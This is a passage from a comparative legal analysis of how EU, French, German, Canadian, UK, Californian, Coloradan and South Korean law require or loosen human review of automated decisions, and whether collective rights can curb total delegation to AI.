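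The Amsterdam court's treatment of token human review could help courts apply the new directive. A platform might try to satisfy Article 10(5) by having an employee confirm hundreds of suspensions an hour. The ruling doesn't bind anyone interpreting the directive, because it came from a Dutch court and concerned another law, but it shows that judges can check a company's claim that a human made the decision.

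In October 2023, after the drivers had won the right to this information, an Amsterdam court found that Uber had still not told two of them enough about why it had closed their accounts. By then, the penalties for non-compliance, which accrued daily, had reached 584,000 euros. Even if Uber had fully complied, the drivers would have learned how its systems treated them but gained no say in how it sets fares.

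The French drivers whose complaints led to the Dutch authority's fine took a different route and got further. The human rights league that represented them filed a collective complaint with CNIL, the French data protection authority. PersonalData.IO's *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority* (2026), a press release from a Swiss association that helps people retrieve their data from apps, credits the association's research with revealing that Uber deactivated drivers automatically. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) lists three fines that followed from the complaint:

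| Date | Fine | Breach |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 10 million euros | Failure to inform drivers properly |
| July 2024 | 290 million euros | Transfers of data outside the EU |
| August 2026 | 825 million euros | Automated deactivation of accounts |

Uber called the largest fine disproportionate and said its policies include human reviews, according to Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. The complaint changed the practice even for drivers who had never complained, but a fine does not compensate the drivers who lost income.

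### Access requests under the data omnibus

Both groups needed the GDPR's right of access, which the data omnibus could weaken. An organisation can currently refuse or charge for an access request if it is manifestly unfounded or excessive. People don't have to give a reason for asking. The Court of Justice confirmed in October 2023 that a patient could request his dental records to prepare a claim against the dentist, even though that purpose was unrelated to data protection.

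The Commission's proposal would also let an organisation refuse a request if the person "abuses" the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. The organisation would need to show only reasonable grounds for believing that a request was excessive. Workers usually want their data for other purposes, such as checking their pay, proving that they are employees or preparing to negotiate. Uber had already argued that the drivers were abusing their right of access by using it collectively. An Amsterdam court rejected this argument in 2021, but the proposed wording would give companies a better basis for making it again.

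The Commission seems to have had a narrower problem in mind. Its examples include someone who makes a request and offers to withdraw it in return for a benefit, which sounds like a person demanding money to drop the matter. But the example would also closely fit a union that asks 500 members to file requests during a pay dispute and then agrees to withdraw them as part of the settlement, even though the union is only bargaining.

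Where countries have adopted the Platform Work Directive, couriers would lose less, because their right to information under it doesn't depend on why they want it. Warehouse and call centre staff have no equivalent right. Coordinated access requests are one of the few ways they can find out how the software that manages them works, and if a company refused, each of them would have to complain or sue before learning anything.

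### Collective tools in the AI Act and the GDPR

The AI Act's main provision for workers as a group is Article 26(7). Before an employer uses a high-risk AI system at the workplace, it must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers that they will be subject to the system. This duty takes effect at the same time as the rest of Article 26. It does not give workers a right to be consulted, but it leaves in place any rights they have under other laws.

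The phrase "subject to" may also leave out people whose work is changing. An employer that uses a high-risk system to rate its staff clearly has to tell them. It's less clear whether the benefits agency must tell its caseworkers about the system that ranks claims, because the system scores the claimants. The caseworkers could still lose their skills or their jobs because of it.

Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain to a data protection authority or go to court for them. This helps when someone can't afford a lawyer or fears an employer's reaction. Member states may also let organisations act without anyone's authorisation, which would help people who never learn that a system harmed them, but not every state has done so. The Court of Justice held in 2022, in a German case against Meta, that a consumer organisation acting without authorisation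 doesn't have to identify a specific person whose data protection rights the company has infringed.

Consumers have another route through representative actions, which are lawsuits that approved organisations bring to protect consumers' collective interests. The AI Act amended a 2020 EU directive so that these organisations can enforce the Act in this way. Once the Act's oversight duties apply, a bank would infringe them if it gave its loan officers no authority to depart from a high-risk credit model. A consumer organisation could then ask a court to order the bank to stop. To get this order, it wouldn't have to prove that any borrower had lost money, or that the bank had acted deliberately or carelessly. It could also seek compensation for the borrowers.

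This is much stronger than the complaint under Article 85, because a court has to decide the case. But it protects people only as consumers, which includes the bank's borrowers but generally not Uber drivers or benefit claimants.

### Can a group alter or stop a system?

These provisions give groups quite different powers:

| Provision | Who can use it | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13, Platform Work Directive | Representatives of platform employees | A dialogue before the platform introduces or substantially changes a system |
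| Article 10, Platform Work Directive | The same representatives | Involvement in an evaluation, which can oblige the platform to change or withdraw a system |
| Article 26(7), AI Act | Workers and their representatives | Advance notice |
| Article 80, GDPR | Non-profit organisations | A complaint or lawsuit that can end an unlawful practice |
| Representative actions | Approved consumer organisations | A court order to end an unlawful practice, or compensation |

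A group can force a change to a system only if the system breaks the law. This still achieves more than overturning one refusal, because the change applies to everyone. But if the couriers' ranking system is accurate, free of discrimination and deeply unpopular, their representatives can only argue against it. Their best chance of changing it is to make the platform want an agreement, through bargaining or the threat of a strike. The rights to information and private communication make both easier, and I expect that to matter more in practice than the consultation itself.

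The strongest provisions apply narrowly. The Platform Work Directive covers companies that organise paid work through an app, but not those that mainly rent out or share assets. It does not cover ordinary offices, hospitals and warehouses, even if they manage staff with similar software. Governments could extend the rules to these workplaces, but Eurofound reports that Germany has no plans to do so. Representative actions apply to many more companies, but only to their dealings with consumers.

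Political pressure has so far mainly delayed the directive. Its text is intact, but 23 governments missed the deadline for putting it into effect. Unions and consumer organisations have staff, money and a reason to keep campaigning, which individual claimants usually lack. The Uber complaint needed that kind of persistence, since the largest fine came about six years later. This supports Jedlička's view that societies push back, provided that the organisations leading that resistance survive.

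None of these provisions limits total delegation. The duty to employ enough overseers comes closest, but it concerns the people needed to check the software, who may be few. More unusually, Article 17 of the directive requires platforms to tell authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through them and, on request, their average hours and income. Platforms must normally update these figures every six months. A union could use them to track a decline in a platform's dependence on human workers, but the decline would not trigger any duty.

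Consultation also depends on having workers to consult. The 2002 directive covers threats to employment, so a ride-hailing company that plans to replace its drivers with self-driving cars may have to discuss the plan with its employees' representatives. Once the drivers have gone, none are left to take part in the next evaluation or strike over its results. The duty to consult can end even earlier, because the directive lets countries exempt companies with fewer than 50 employees.

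## Constitutional and administrative limits on automated government decisions

Government bodies generally need a legal basis for what they do to people, whereas a private company such as a courier platform may automate whatever no law forbids. Public law can therefore specify in advance which decisions government bodies may automate. The GDPR allows this through an exception to Article 22 for decisions that EU or national law authorises. France and Germany have passed such laws, with conditions, and Canada's federal government has bound its departments through an internal directive.

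The conditions differ from the safeguards in the GDPR and the AI Act because they concern the state's own powers as well as the person affected. In Germany, the use of automation depends on whether a legal provision permits it and whether the decision calls for judgement. In France, much depends on whether the authority understands its own algorithm.

### France: an authority must master its algorithm

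In 2018 the French parliament amended its 1978 data protection law to fit the GDPR. One amendment let public bodies make individual decisions, such as refusing a permit, solely on the basis of an algorithm. A group of senators challenged it before the Constitutional Council (Conseil constitutionnel), which can review laws before they take effect. They argued that an administration that lets an algorithm decide gives up its power to assess each person's situation. They also argued that if the algorithm revises its own rules as it learns, officials can't know which rules it applied. In their view, the administration would then have handed over to software rule-making power that the Constitution gives to the prime minister.

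The Council upheld the amendment on 12 June 2018, in decision 2018-765 DC. It reasoned that the algorithm would only apply rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance, so the authority would not be giving up any rule-making power. It also relied on several safeguards:

- The decision must disclose that it rests on an algorithm, and the authority must explain the algorithm's main features on request. If it can't do that without revealing a protected secret, it may not let the algorithm decide alone.
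- The person must be able to appeal within the administration, and whoever decides the appeal may not rely exclusively on the algorithm.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as health, ethnicity or trade union membership.

The ban on sensitive data excludes much welfare work from automated decision-making, because disability benefit claims nearly always involve health data. The appeal rule also requires an agency to keep at least a few people who can decide cases themselves.

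The last and most far-reaching safeguard requires the authority to master the processing and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how it applied the algorithm to them. The Council therefore concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules can't be the sole basis of a decision unless the authority controls and validates the revisions.

This still allows some machine learning. A housing agency couldn't let a model decide applications alone if the model adjusts itself after each one, because nobody would have approved the rule it applies to the next. But many models stop learning before anyone uses them and change only when the developer releases a new version, which the agency could test and approve. If the agency rents a language model that the supplier updates without notice, it would have to insist on a fixed version or keep a person involved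 in the decision.

A fixed model could still fail the requirement to explain. The agency may be able to show an applicant that a higher income would have reversed the refusal, which the Court of Justice suggested might be enough under the GDPR. But the Council assumed that the criteria were defined in advance, and nobody at the agency wrote the criteria that a large neural network uses. Read strictly, the decision stops current language models from deciding applications on their own. A more lenient court might accept thorough testing and documentation as mastery of the system, and the Council didn't specify how much detail an explanation needs.

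Later French law has kept this approach. The duty of mastery is now in Article 47 of the amended 1978 law, and since July 2020 a solely automated decision that omits the required notice has been void. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) covers a students' union's challenge to the secrecy of the algorithms that universities use to sort applications. The Council allowed some secrecy but required universities to publish their criteria after admissions closed and to disclose how far they had used algorithms. In 2023 it approved a trial of algorithmic video surveillance for events including the Paris Olympics, partly because humans would keep control of the system's development and changes. The Council's file for that case lists the 2018 decision among its precedents on algorithms. The cameras only alerted a person, so the idea of human mastery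 has begun to extend to systems that don't make decisions themselves.

### Germany: no discretion for software

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, allows authorities to issue an administrative act entirely by software only if a legal provision permits this and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. An administrative act is an authority's binding decision in an individual case.

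An authority has discretion when the law lets it choose what to do. If someone builds a shed without permission, the building authority may be free to order its demolition or leave it standing. A margin of judgement is narrower. It exists when the law uses an open term and gives the authority much of the final say on whether the term applies, as when examiners grade an essay. In both situations, the legislature leaves part of the decision to whoever handles the case and expects that person to weigh the circumstances. No such weighing is needed when the law fixes the result once the facts are known.

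According to Ludwigs and Velling, a law modernising tax procedure introduced section 35a on 1 January 2017. The section authorises nothing by itself, so each field needs its own provision. Gesetze Bayern's *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, for example, lets regional broadcasters issue broadcasting fee notices automatically and repeats the ban on discretion. Most households owe the same flat fee, so these are among the simplest government decisions.

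People's circumstances don't always fit the form, so an automated process can miss facts that matter to a case. A bill in the Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, a state parliament, therefore combined a copy of section 35a with a duty for the authority to take such facts into account when someone reports them.

The biggest exceptions are taxes and social benefits, which have their own procedural codes. The tax code lets tax offices assess people automatically unless there is reason for an official to handle the case, which a taxpayer can supply by writing in a designated field of the return. The social code has a similar rule for benefits. Neither code requires a separate authorisation for each type of decision or repeats the express ban on automating discretion. A German benefits office would therefore work under a looser rule than a broadcaster collecting fees, even though its decisions matter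 far more to the people concerned.

### Functions reserved to humans

Section 35a is a recent version of the older idea that public law may reserve some functions to people. Germany's constitution entrusts judicial power to judges and says that civil servants should normally carry out the permanent exercise of sovereign powers. It was drafted in 1949 without AI in mind, and how far the rule on civil servants restricts automation is open to argument. The French rule of 1978 on court rulings about someone's behaviour reflects the same idea.

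Austrian administrative procedure reserves a more modest role for humans, requiring an authorised official to approve written decisions. A ministerial draft published by the Austrian Parliament would provide for fully automated decisions and for chatbots that take applications. Parliament can remove the approval requirement by ordinary law because an ordinary law created it. Transferring judging away from judges would normally require a constitutional amendment, which needs much wider agreement.

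Reserving a function for humans comes closer to limiting total delegation than anything in the GDPR or the AI Act, because the restriction applies however accurate the software becomes. But it may preserve little more than the human's formal role, since a human still delivers the judgment when a judge signs one that an AI system researched, reasoned and drafted.

### Canada: more impact, more human involvement

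Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019 and covers about 97 federal institutions. It comes from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers that oversees government spending. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, it applies even to systems that only assist an official, such as software that gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of someone's file. The directive would therefore cover a file summariser like the one that might escape the AI Act's oversight duty.

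Before using a system, a department must complete the questionnaire described in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points in total, and the percentage scored determines which of four levels the system is assigned. The table combines the thresholds for these levels with the requirements in the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the consultation draft for the version adopted in 2025.

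| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0–25% | 26–50% | 51–75% | 76–100% |
| Who may make the final decision | Software | Software | A human | A human |
| Explanation | General, published online | Also individual reasons for a refusal | As Level II | As Level II |
| Expert review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Who approves the system | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

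Suppose a federal department builds a system for handling benefit claims. The first version only flags incomplete claims that seem worth following up. It scores 40 points, or 24 per cent, which places it at Level I. The department must publish a general description of how the system works, and a senior official approves the system.

The second version ranks claims by how suspicious they look and recommends refusals. It scores 95 points, or 56 per cent, which puts it at Level III. A caseworker must now check whether the recommendation is accurate and appropriate, and make the final decision. The department must give refused claimants reasons without being asked, including the main factors behind the output and how officers used it. Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a similar explanation. If a third version drew on much more sensitive data and its errors were hard to reverse,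 it might score 130 points, or 77 per cent. Ministers on the Treasury Board would then have to approve it.

However, the department can lower the system's level by doing well on another 41 questions about mitigation, worth up to 77 points. These cover matters such as consultation, data quality, privacy and appeals. If the department earns at least 80 per cent of those points, its risk score falls by 15 per cent. The second version's 95 points become about 81, or 48 per cent, and the system drops to Level II. Software may now refuse claims without a caseworker deciding, although a refusal hurts the claimant as much as before. Better data and appeals may well reduce the number of wrong refusals, but it is less obvious why they should make the human decision unnecessary.

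The weighting is also a little odd, since questions about the system's impact on rights, health, income and so on account for at most 52 of the 169 points, fewer than the 55 for questions about data. A department that doesn't know the answer to a question is supposed to choose the option with the lowest score. Not knowing how the algorithm works could therefore help a Canadian department qualify for a lower level of human involvement, whereas a French authority that doesn't understand its algorithm isn't allowed to use it to make decisions without human involvement. The Canadian department has to repeat the assessment before putting the system to use, and by then it should know some of the missing answers.

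In *Directive*, a legal analysis of the directive's current version, Mabkhout (2026) confirms that only Levels III and IV require a human to make the final decision. Mabkhout criticises the directive for not addressing automation bias when the system plays a large part in that decision. The directive is also an internal instruction and gives people no concrete remedy if a department breaks it. The Treasury Board could withhold a department's funding, which would be a strong sanction if used. By early 2026, departments had published only 32 impact assessments, while a federal register listed more than 400 AI systems. The comparison overstates non-compliance, since many of those systems were still under development or outside the directive's scope, but Mabkhout takes it as a sign that the directive has had limited effect so far.

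### When the software only advises

The French and German limits apply only to decisions that are "solely" or "entirely" automated, so an authority can avoid them by having an official decide with the software's advice. The boundary is hard to find in practice, and a Council of Europe study calls decisions near it "quasi-automated". The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, found that most employers using automated recruitment tools believed the tools only supported their decisions, but the evidence showed that in practice the tools alone determined the outcome. Those were private employers, but a public office with a backlog could easily make the same mistake.

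This weakens section 35a most in discretionary decisions, where it matters most. Because software can't exercise discretion alone, AI will be used to advise on these decisions, and the section doesn't limit how much advice it can give. The German government has already drafted a law to bring AI into visa, asylum and migration cases, citing limited resources and rising applications. Some of these cases depend on whether a story is believable or a hardship is exceptional.

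General administrative law offers some protection. In German law, an official who has discretion but doesn't use it makes a legal error, and a court can annul the decision for that reason alone. Canadian law has a similar doctrine, and Mabkhout cites scholars who argue that software can unlawfully restrict officials' discretion by steering them towards certain results. An officer who accepted 500 recommendations in a row without considering the cases could therefore lose in court, but a claimant with only one refusal letter usually can't prove that this happened. The Canadian draft would help, because it requires departments to record how often people override a system and to use those records to correct problems.

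All three sets of rules also apply only when the government makes a decision about somebody. Canada's guide expressly leaves out policy decisions, research and the drafting of documents, so a ministry that used AI to draft laws would not have to assess the AI's impact under the directive. The guide also excludes national security systems and the Canada Revenue Agency, which handles the tax affairs of nearly every adult in the country.

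### Do these limits keep the state dependent on people?

These rules apply only to the state, so they don't limit AI's influence on the economy and culture. But they give people a more collective kind of power than a right to contest one refusal. If German voters elect a parliament that wants humans to handle fee notices or permits again, it can repeal the provision that authorises automation without having to prove discrimination or any other breach of the law, and the practice must stop for everyone. Canada's requirement that ministers approve Level IV systems resembles Green's proposal for democratic approval before an agency uses an algorithm, although it applies to few systems and involves neither parliament nor the public.

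A repeal is only useful if somebody can do the work afterwards, and none of the three countries' rules ensures that. The 2023 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* required continuity plans in case a higher-impact system became unavailable, but the 2024 draft proposed dropping them. Even a good continuity plan may provide for a backup server rather than enough caseworkers to take over the work.

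Germany's ban on automated discretion protects the jobs of people who exercise judgement, but a legislature can remove the need for judgement. If a law allows "appropriate" help for families in hardship, parliament could replace that word with a table of incomes and payments. No discretion would then remain, and another provision could authorise full automation. The German government's modernisation agenda already calls for laws that make automation possible. Fixed rules are predictable and prevent officials from playing favourites, and parliament would make the change openly, which is a form of explicit influence. But the change would also remove the need for the staff who used to decide what was appropriate, and nobody has to assess the combined effect of many such changes.

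The French duty of mastery could outlast other human checks because it becomes stricter as models become harder to understand. The argument that human checks are stopgaps assumes instead that better AI makes them less worthwhile. Under the French rule, an agency whose experts have all left might lose the right to let its algorithm decide alone. But if the agency can satisfy the rule with documents from its supplier, or with explanations written by another AI system, it could comply for years after its own staff had stopped understanding the algorithm. The 2018 decision places the duty on the authority itself, which is a good argument against accepting these substitutes, but it doesn't directly address whether they are enough.

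Political pressure has sometimes strengthened these limits. Canada's directive at first covered only services to people outside government, but it now covers decisions about federal employees too. The Government of Canada's *Quatrième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décision automatisée* (2025) summarises the latest review, which aimed to reduce the number of excluded organisations and monitor compliance more closely. This is the kind of resistance Jedlička expects. But the Treasury Board can rewrite the directive without a vote in parliament, and departments can apply for exceptions. The French rule is better protected. If parliament let self-revising algorithms decide alone, 60 members of either chamber could refer the law to the Constitutional Council before it took effect, and people affected by it could still challenge it later through the courts.

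## Comparable rules in the United Kingdom, South Korea and the United States

British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament the way France's Constitutional Council can strike down a French law. Britain kept the GDPR as domestic law when it left the EU, and Parliament later used an ordinary Act to replace Article 22. California, Colorado and South Korea have also written rules on human review or explanation, under pressure from businesses worried about costs and competitiveness.

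### The United Kingdom: automate first, review on request

Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. For most decisions, organisations no longer need one of the old article's three grounds (contract, law or explicit consent) to let software decide alone. A lender whose staff could easily assess every application can now automate them all, as long as it has an ordinary legal basis for using the data. Inside Privacy quotes the regulator describing a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The UK change goes further than the EU's data omnibus, which would keep the three grounds.

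Article 22C requires the organisation, as safeguards, to tell people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Article 22B keeps tighter limits on decisions based on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. Software may make these decisions alone only with explicit consent, or where a contract or law provides the ground and there is also a substantial public interest.

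The safeguards apply only if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in the decision. The Act doesn't define this phrase, though it requires organisations to consider how far the decision depends on profiling. With the approval of both Houses of Parliament, ministers can make regulations specifying which kinds of case do or don't have meaningful human involvement. They can't use the regulations to amend Article 22C, but they could exempt many decisions from it by declaring that a light check counts as meaningful involvement.

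The best guide for now is the ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Its criteria for the reviewer largely match those in the EU guidelines of 2017. It specifies that the reviewer must review every decision before it takes effect, so spot checks don't count. A person's role in designing the system doesn't count either. The Information Commission took over the ICO's work on 30 September, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). In November, the Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming.

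In a case study on recruitment, the ICO describes a tool that rates candidates green, amber or red. The hiring manager was trained to review every candidate, but she concentrates on the greens and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, even though she clicked to reject each candidate. The employer must either give every candidate real consideration or apply the safeguards for solely automated decisions.

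The safeguards take much less human work than properly considering every application. If an employer receives 1,000 applications, giving each one five minutes of proper attention would take about 83 hours. If software rejects 950 of the applicants and 2 per cent of those ask for a half-hour review, the reviews take less than ten hours. The employer may choose either arrangement.

The Act's requirements for the security services are even weaker. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human being an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the result. A decision would therefore not count as entirely automated if an officer had that opportunity but never used it.

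Article 22C doesn't apply where a person takes a meaningful part in the decision, however much the software influenced the result. For public authorities, older case law may fill part of this gap. In *Tameside* (1976), the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to find out what he needs to know before deciding. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an official who relies substantially on an AI recommendation should therefore inquire into the system's suitability and reliability as well as the facts of the case. This duty would resemble the French duty to master an algorithm but be weaker, because courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it knew enough. The legal scholar Paul Craig suggests closer scrutiny where AI threatens fundamental rights. Huq thinks the existing test is adequate, because information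 about a system becomes more important as officials rely on it more heavily.

### California: how a reviewer takes a business outside the rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted its rules in July 2025, and they became final that September, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. Businesses must comply with the rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027.

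That part covers technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as human involvement, a reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, review it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2025). A business whose reviewers meet this test owes applicants none of the rights described below. The test sets no minimum time per case, and a reviewer who always agrees with the software could still pass if she had analysed the files.

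The California Privacy Protection Agency originally planned to regulate much more. Its earlier *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* included technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decisions, which would have covered many scores and rankings that a person reviews. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, objected that the agency was exceeding its legal powers by turning a privacy law into broad AI regulation. It wanted the opt-out limited to decisions made without human involvement. Governor Gavin Newsom also warned the agency about costs and the state's lead in technology. In May 2025, the agency narrowed the definition along the lines CalChamber had requested.

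In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) compares California's final rules with Colorado's. Before a Californian business uses a covered system, it must tell people how the system works and how the business will make the decision if they opt out. People can also ask for information about a decision, including the system's parameters, its specific output and how the business used that output.

The opt-out could matter beyond the individual because it lets people refuse an automated decision in advance. If a fifth of a large landlord's applicants opted out, the landlord would need another way to assess them and staff to do it. Applicants who coordinated could make full automation expensive, which would give them some explicit influence over how the landlord decides. But a business can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Appeals usually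 need fewer staff, so many businesses will probably prefer them. The opt-out also doesn't apply to some hiring and admissions tools that only assess ability, provided they work and don't unlawfully discriminate.

### Colorado: a law replaced before it started

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 covered systems that made an important decision about someone or were a substantial factor in making it. A person who received an unfavorable decision was entitled to a statement of the principal reasons, a chance to correct wrong data, and an appeal with human review where technically feasible. Developers and deployers also had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

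These Colorado provisions never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024 despite reservations about its effect on the technology industry, and legislators later moved its start from February to 30 June 2026. According to Byte Back (2026), critics objected to its broad scope, the burden on businesses and uncertainty about how to comply. Elon Musk's company x.AI challenged the law in federal court, and Lowenstein Sandler reports that the state's attorney general then said he would not enforce it that summer. President Trump had also issued an executive order against state AI laws.

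Legislators introduced the replacement on 1 May 2026 and passed it on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later, according to Digital Policy Alert. A bipartisan legislative committee had recommended the changes. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes them to concern about overregulation, reflected in the federal government's campaign against state laws and in the EU's decision to delay its own AI Act. The new law drops the requirement for impact assessments.

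The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* keeps a wide scope. It applies whether or not a person makes the final decision, as long as a system's output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people. It covers decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential public services.

After an adverse decision, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the system's role in it. The bill doesn't expressly require the principal reasons, though it requires the attorney general to clarify the disclosures through rules. People can also ask for human review. The bill's definition requires the reviewer to have training and authority, consider the primary evidence where it is available, and not "default to the system output".

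But a deployer has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The test in the 2024 Act was whether human review was technically feasible, and a company can nearly always arrange for a person to read a file. Commercial reasonableness depends on cost, so as software gets cheaper and more accurate, a company will find it easier to argue that paying people to repeat the software's work isn't reasonable. The wording of the law therefore exposes the appeal right to the same pressure that, in the gradual disempowerment argument, makes human checks temporary.

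The new law is tougher than the old one in one respect. It voids contract clauses that would indemnify a company for its own discriminatory use of these systems (Holland & Knight, 2026). However, only the attorney general can enforce the law.

The argument has moved to the attorney general's rules, which he published as an interim draft in October 2026. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations, and complained that the state had published no quantitative analysis of the costs. If the state wouldn't delay all the duties, he suggested phasing them in, starting with the most important, such as meaningful human review. The draft kept the start date of 1 January 2027, but the attorney general promised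 to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Consumer groups including EPIC pressed for stronger rules.

### South Korea: broad duties and delayed fines

South Korea's National Assembly passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen describes it as following the AI Acts of the EU and Colorado. Colorado's Act was repealed less than four months after South Korea's took effect.

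The Act's main duties concern "high-impact" AI. Cooley (2026) list healthcare, energy, transport, hiring and biometric analysis among the areas it covers, and the government can add others by decree. Companies must assess whether their systems qualify, and can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to decide. Article 34, as the Future of Privacy Forum (2025) summarises it, requires companies that provide high-impact AI, or products and services using it, to:

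- manage its risks
- plan how to explain its results, including the criteria and training data behind them
- protect users
- ensure "human management and supervision"
- keep documents on how they have done so

According to Chambers and Partners, the explanation duty applies only "within technically feasible limits". A company that uses a model nobody can explain may therefore have to explain less. If so, the duty, unlike the French duty of mastery, gives the company little reason to choose a system it understands.

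The government has suspended fines for at least the first year, and the maximum is 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars, which would be a minor expense for a large company. Lee (2025) reported in *S. Korea* that when officials published a draft decree to implement the Act in November 2025, critics called the result "effectively unregulated", while others thought it would harm competitiveness. APC (2025), a network of digital rights groups, had already criticised the Act for concentrating on industrial development, defining high-impact AI narrowly and giving affected people inadequate remedies.

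### One employer under four laws

Suppose the employer with 1,000 applications uses software to rank them. A recruiter reads the 100 highest-ranked files carefully and rejects the other 900 after glancing at their scores. In the UK, those 900 people can demand human intervention, but the other 100 can't. California makes roughly the same distinction. Colorado's law covers everyone the employer rejects, because the ranking affected the outcome for both groups. South Korea treats hiring as a high-impact area, and the supplier's duties there don't depend on how carefully the recruiter reads.

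| Law | Does review by a person take a decision outside it? | What changed under pressure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Articles 22A–22D | Yes, if the involvement is meaningful | Parliament replaced the general prohibition with safeguards | In force; final guidance still to come |
| California, privacy rules | Yes, if the reviewer meets the three-part test | The agency dropped technology that only facilitates decisions | Final; duties start on 1 January 2027 |
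| Colorado, SB 26-189 | No, if the output still affects the outcome | Legislators replaced the 2024 Act before it started | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | The Act sets no such threshold, but the ministry can issue guidelines | The government delayed fines | In force, with fines on hold |

Colorado's approach covers far more of the decisions actually being delegated to automated systems. According to the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), only 1 per cent of UK businesses reported fully automated decision-making in 2024, partly because many classify their systems as decision support. In finance, only 2 per cent of automated decision-making uses were fully autonomous.

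The British and Californian approach has one advantage for collective control: it rewards companies for keeping human reviewers. An employer who pays recruiters to read every file avoids the safeguards. In Colorado, the employer owes the same notices either way and gains no legal benefit from employing more recruiters. The reward works only if reviewing costs less than complying with the safeguards, and for the UK employer above, reviewing takes more than eight times as many hours.

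All four laws leave out a great deal. The UK and US rules, like the old Article 22, mainly concern decisions about particular people. Colorado's law excludes advertising, search and content moderation, through which AI affects culture. It also excludes tools that only summarise or draft, such as the benefits agency's file summariser. South Korea's list is broader and includes energy and transport, where a loss of human skill could affect everyone. But its duty of supervision, like the AI Act's, doesn't require an operator to keep enough people to run a power grid without AI. None of the other laws limits total delegation either.

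### Why lawmakers loosened the rules

Lawmakers had respectable reasons for what they did. Automated decisions can be faster than human ones, and the ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) notes that they can also be more consistent, because an organisation can audit and improve a fixed set of criteria. Britain's welfare department estimates that systems for detecting fraud in one benefit could save £1.6 billion by 2030–31. Vague duties also cost money and may help no one. In one survey, 34 per cent of larger UK firms called regulatory compliance a leading barrier to adopting AI, and uncertainty about compliance was a central complaint in Colorado.

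The industry association techUK supported the British reform partly because most automated decisions are low-risk, which was one of the weaker arguments for it. Its examples included faster logins and personalised services, but decisions like these seldom have a legal or similarly significant effect, so the old Article 22 generally hadn't restricted them. Its other example, initial checks of eligibility for credit, is much closer to the kind of decision the article was meant to cover.

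### Can four cases show that the rules won't last?

All four jurisdictions eased their rules. Britain loosened a rule already in force, California narrowed one in draft, Colorado replaced one that had never applied, and South Korea postponed the fines. Critics of oversight rules predict that legislatures will give up human review to lower costs when businesses complain, which is largely what happened here.

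But these four laws are not independent tests, because Goodwin connects Colorado's change of course with the EU's delay, and during the same few years legislators everywhere were hearing similar warnings about falling behind. Four well-known laws are also a poor sample, because laws that survive quietly attract less attention. Canada's directive is one counterexample, and now covers more decisions than it did at first.

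Lawmakers kept human review. People in Britain who are refused by an automated system can still reach a human reviewer, and Colorado defines the reviewer's job more strictly than Article 22 does. Jedlička would expect this kind of partial result from a society that argues over new technology. Colorado's 2024 Act was also hard to comply with, and legislators might have rewritten it even without competition from other states or countries for the same companies.

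These cases tell us least about the central prediction, that better AI will make human checks seem pointless. Businesses mostly complained about cost, scope and uncertainty. None of the four changes depended on evidence that human reviewers had started to make decisions worse, and the American rules haven't yet applied to anyone. Colorado's test of commercial reasonableness may provide better evidence in a few years, if companies begin to refuse human reviews by arguing that the software is more accurate.

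The British case is the most worrying, because Parliament removed the general prohibition in Article 22 after it had applied for more than seven years and people had won cases with it. Parliament did this even though, according to the ICO, 91 per cent of adults in the UK are concerned that computers will increasingly make important decisions about them without human involvement.

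## Legal duties that refer to society as a whole

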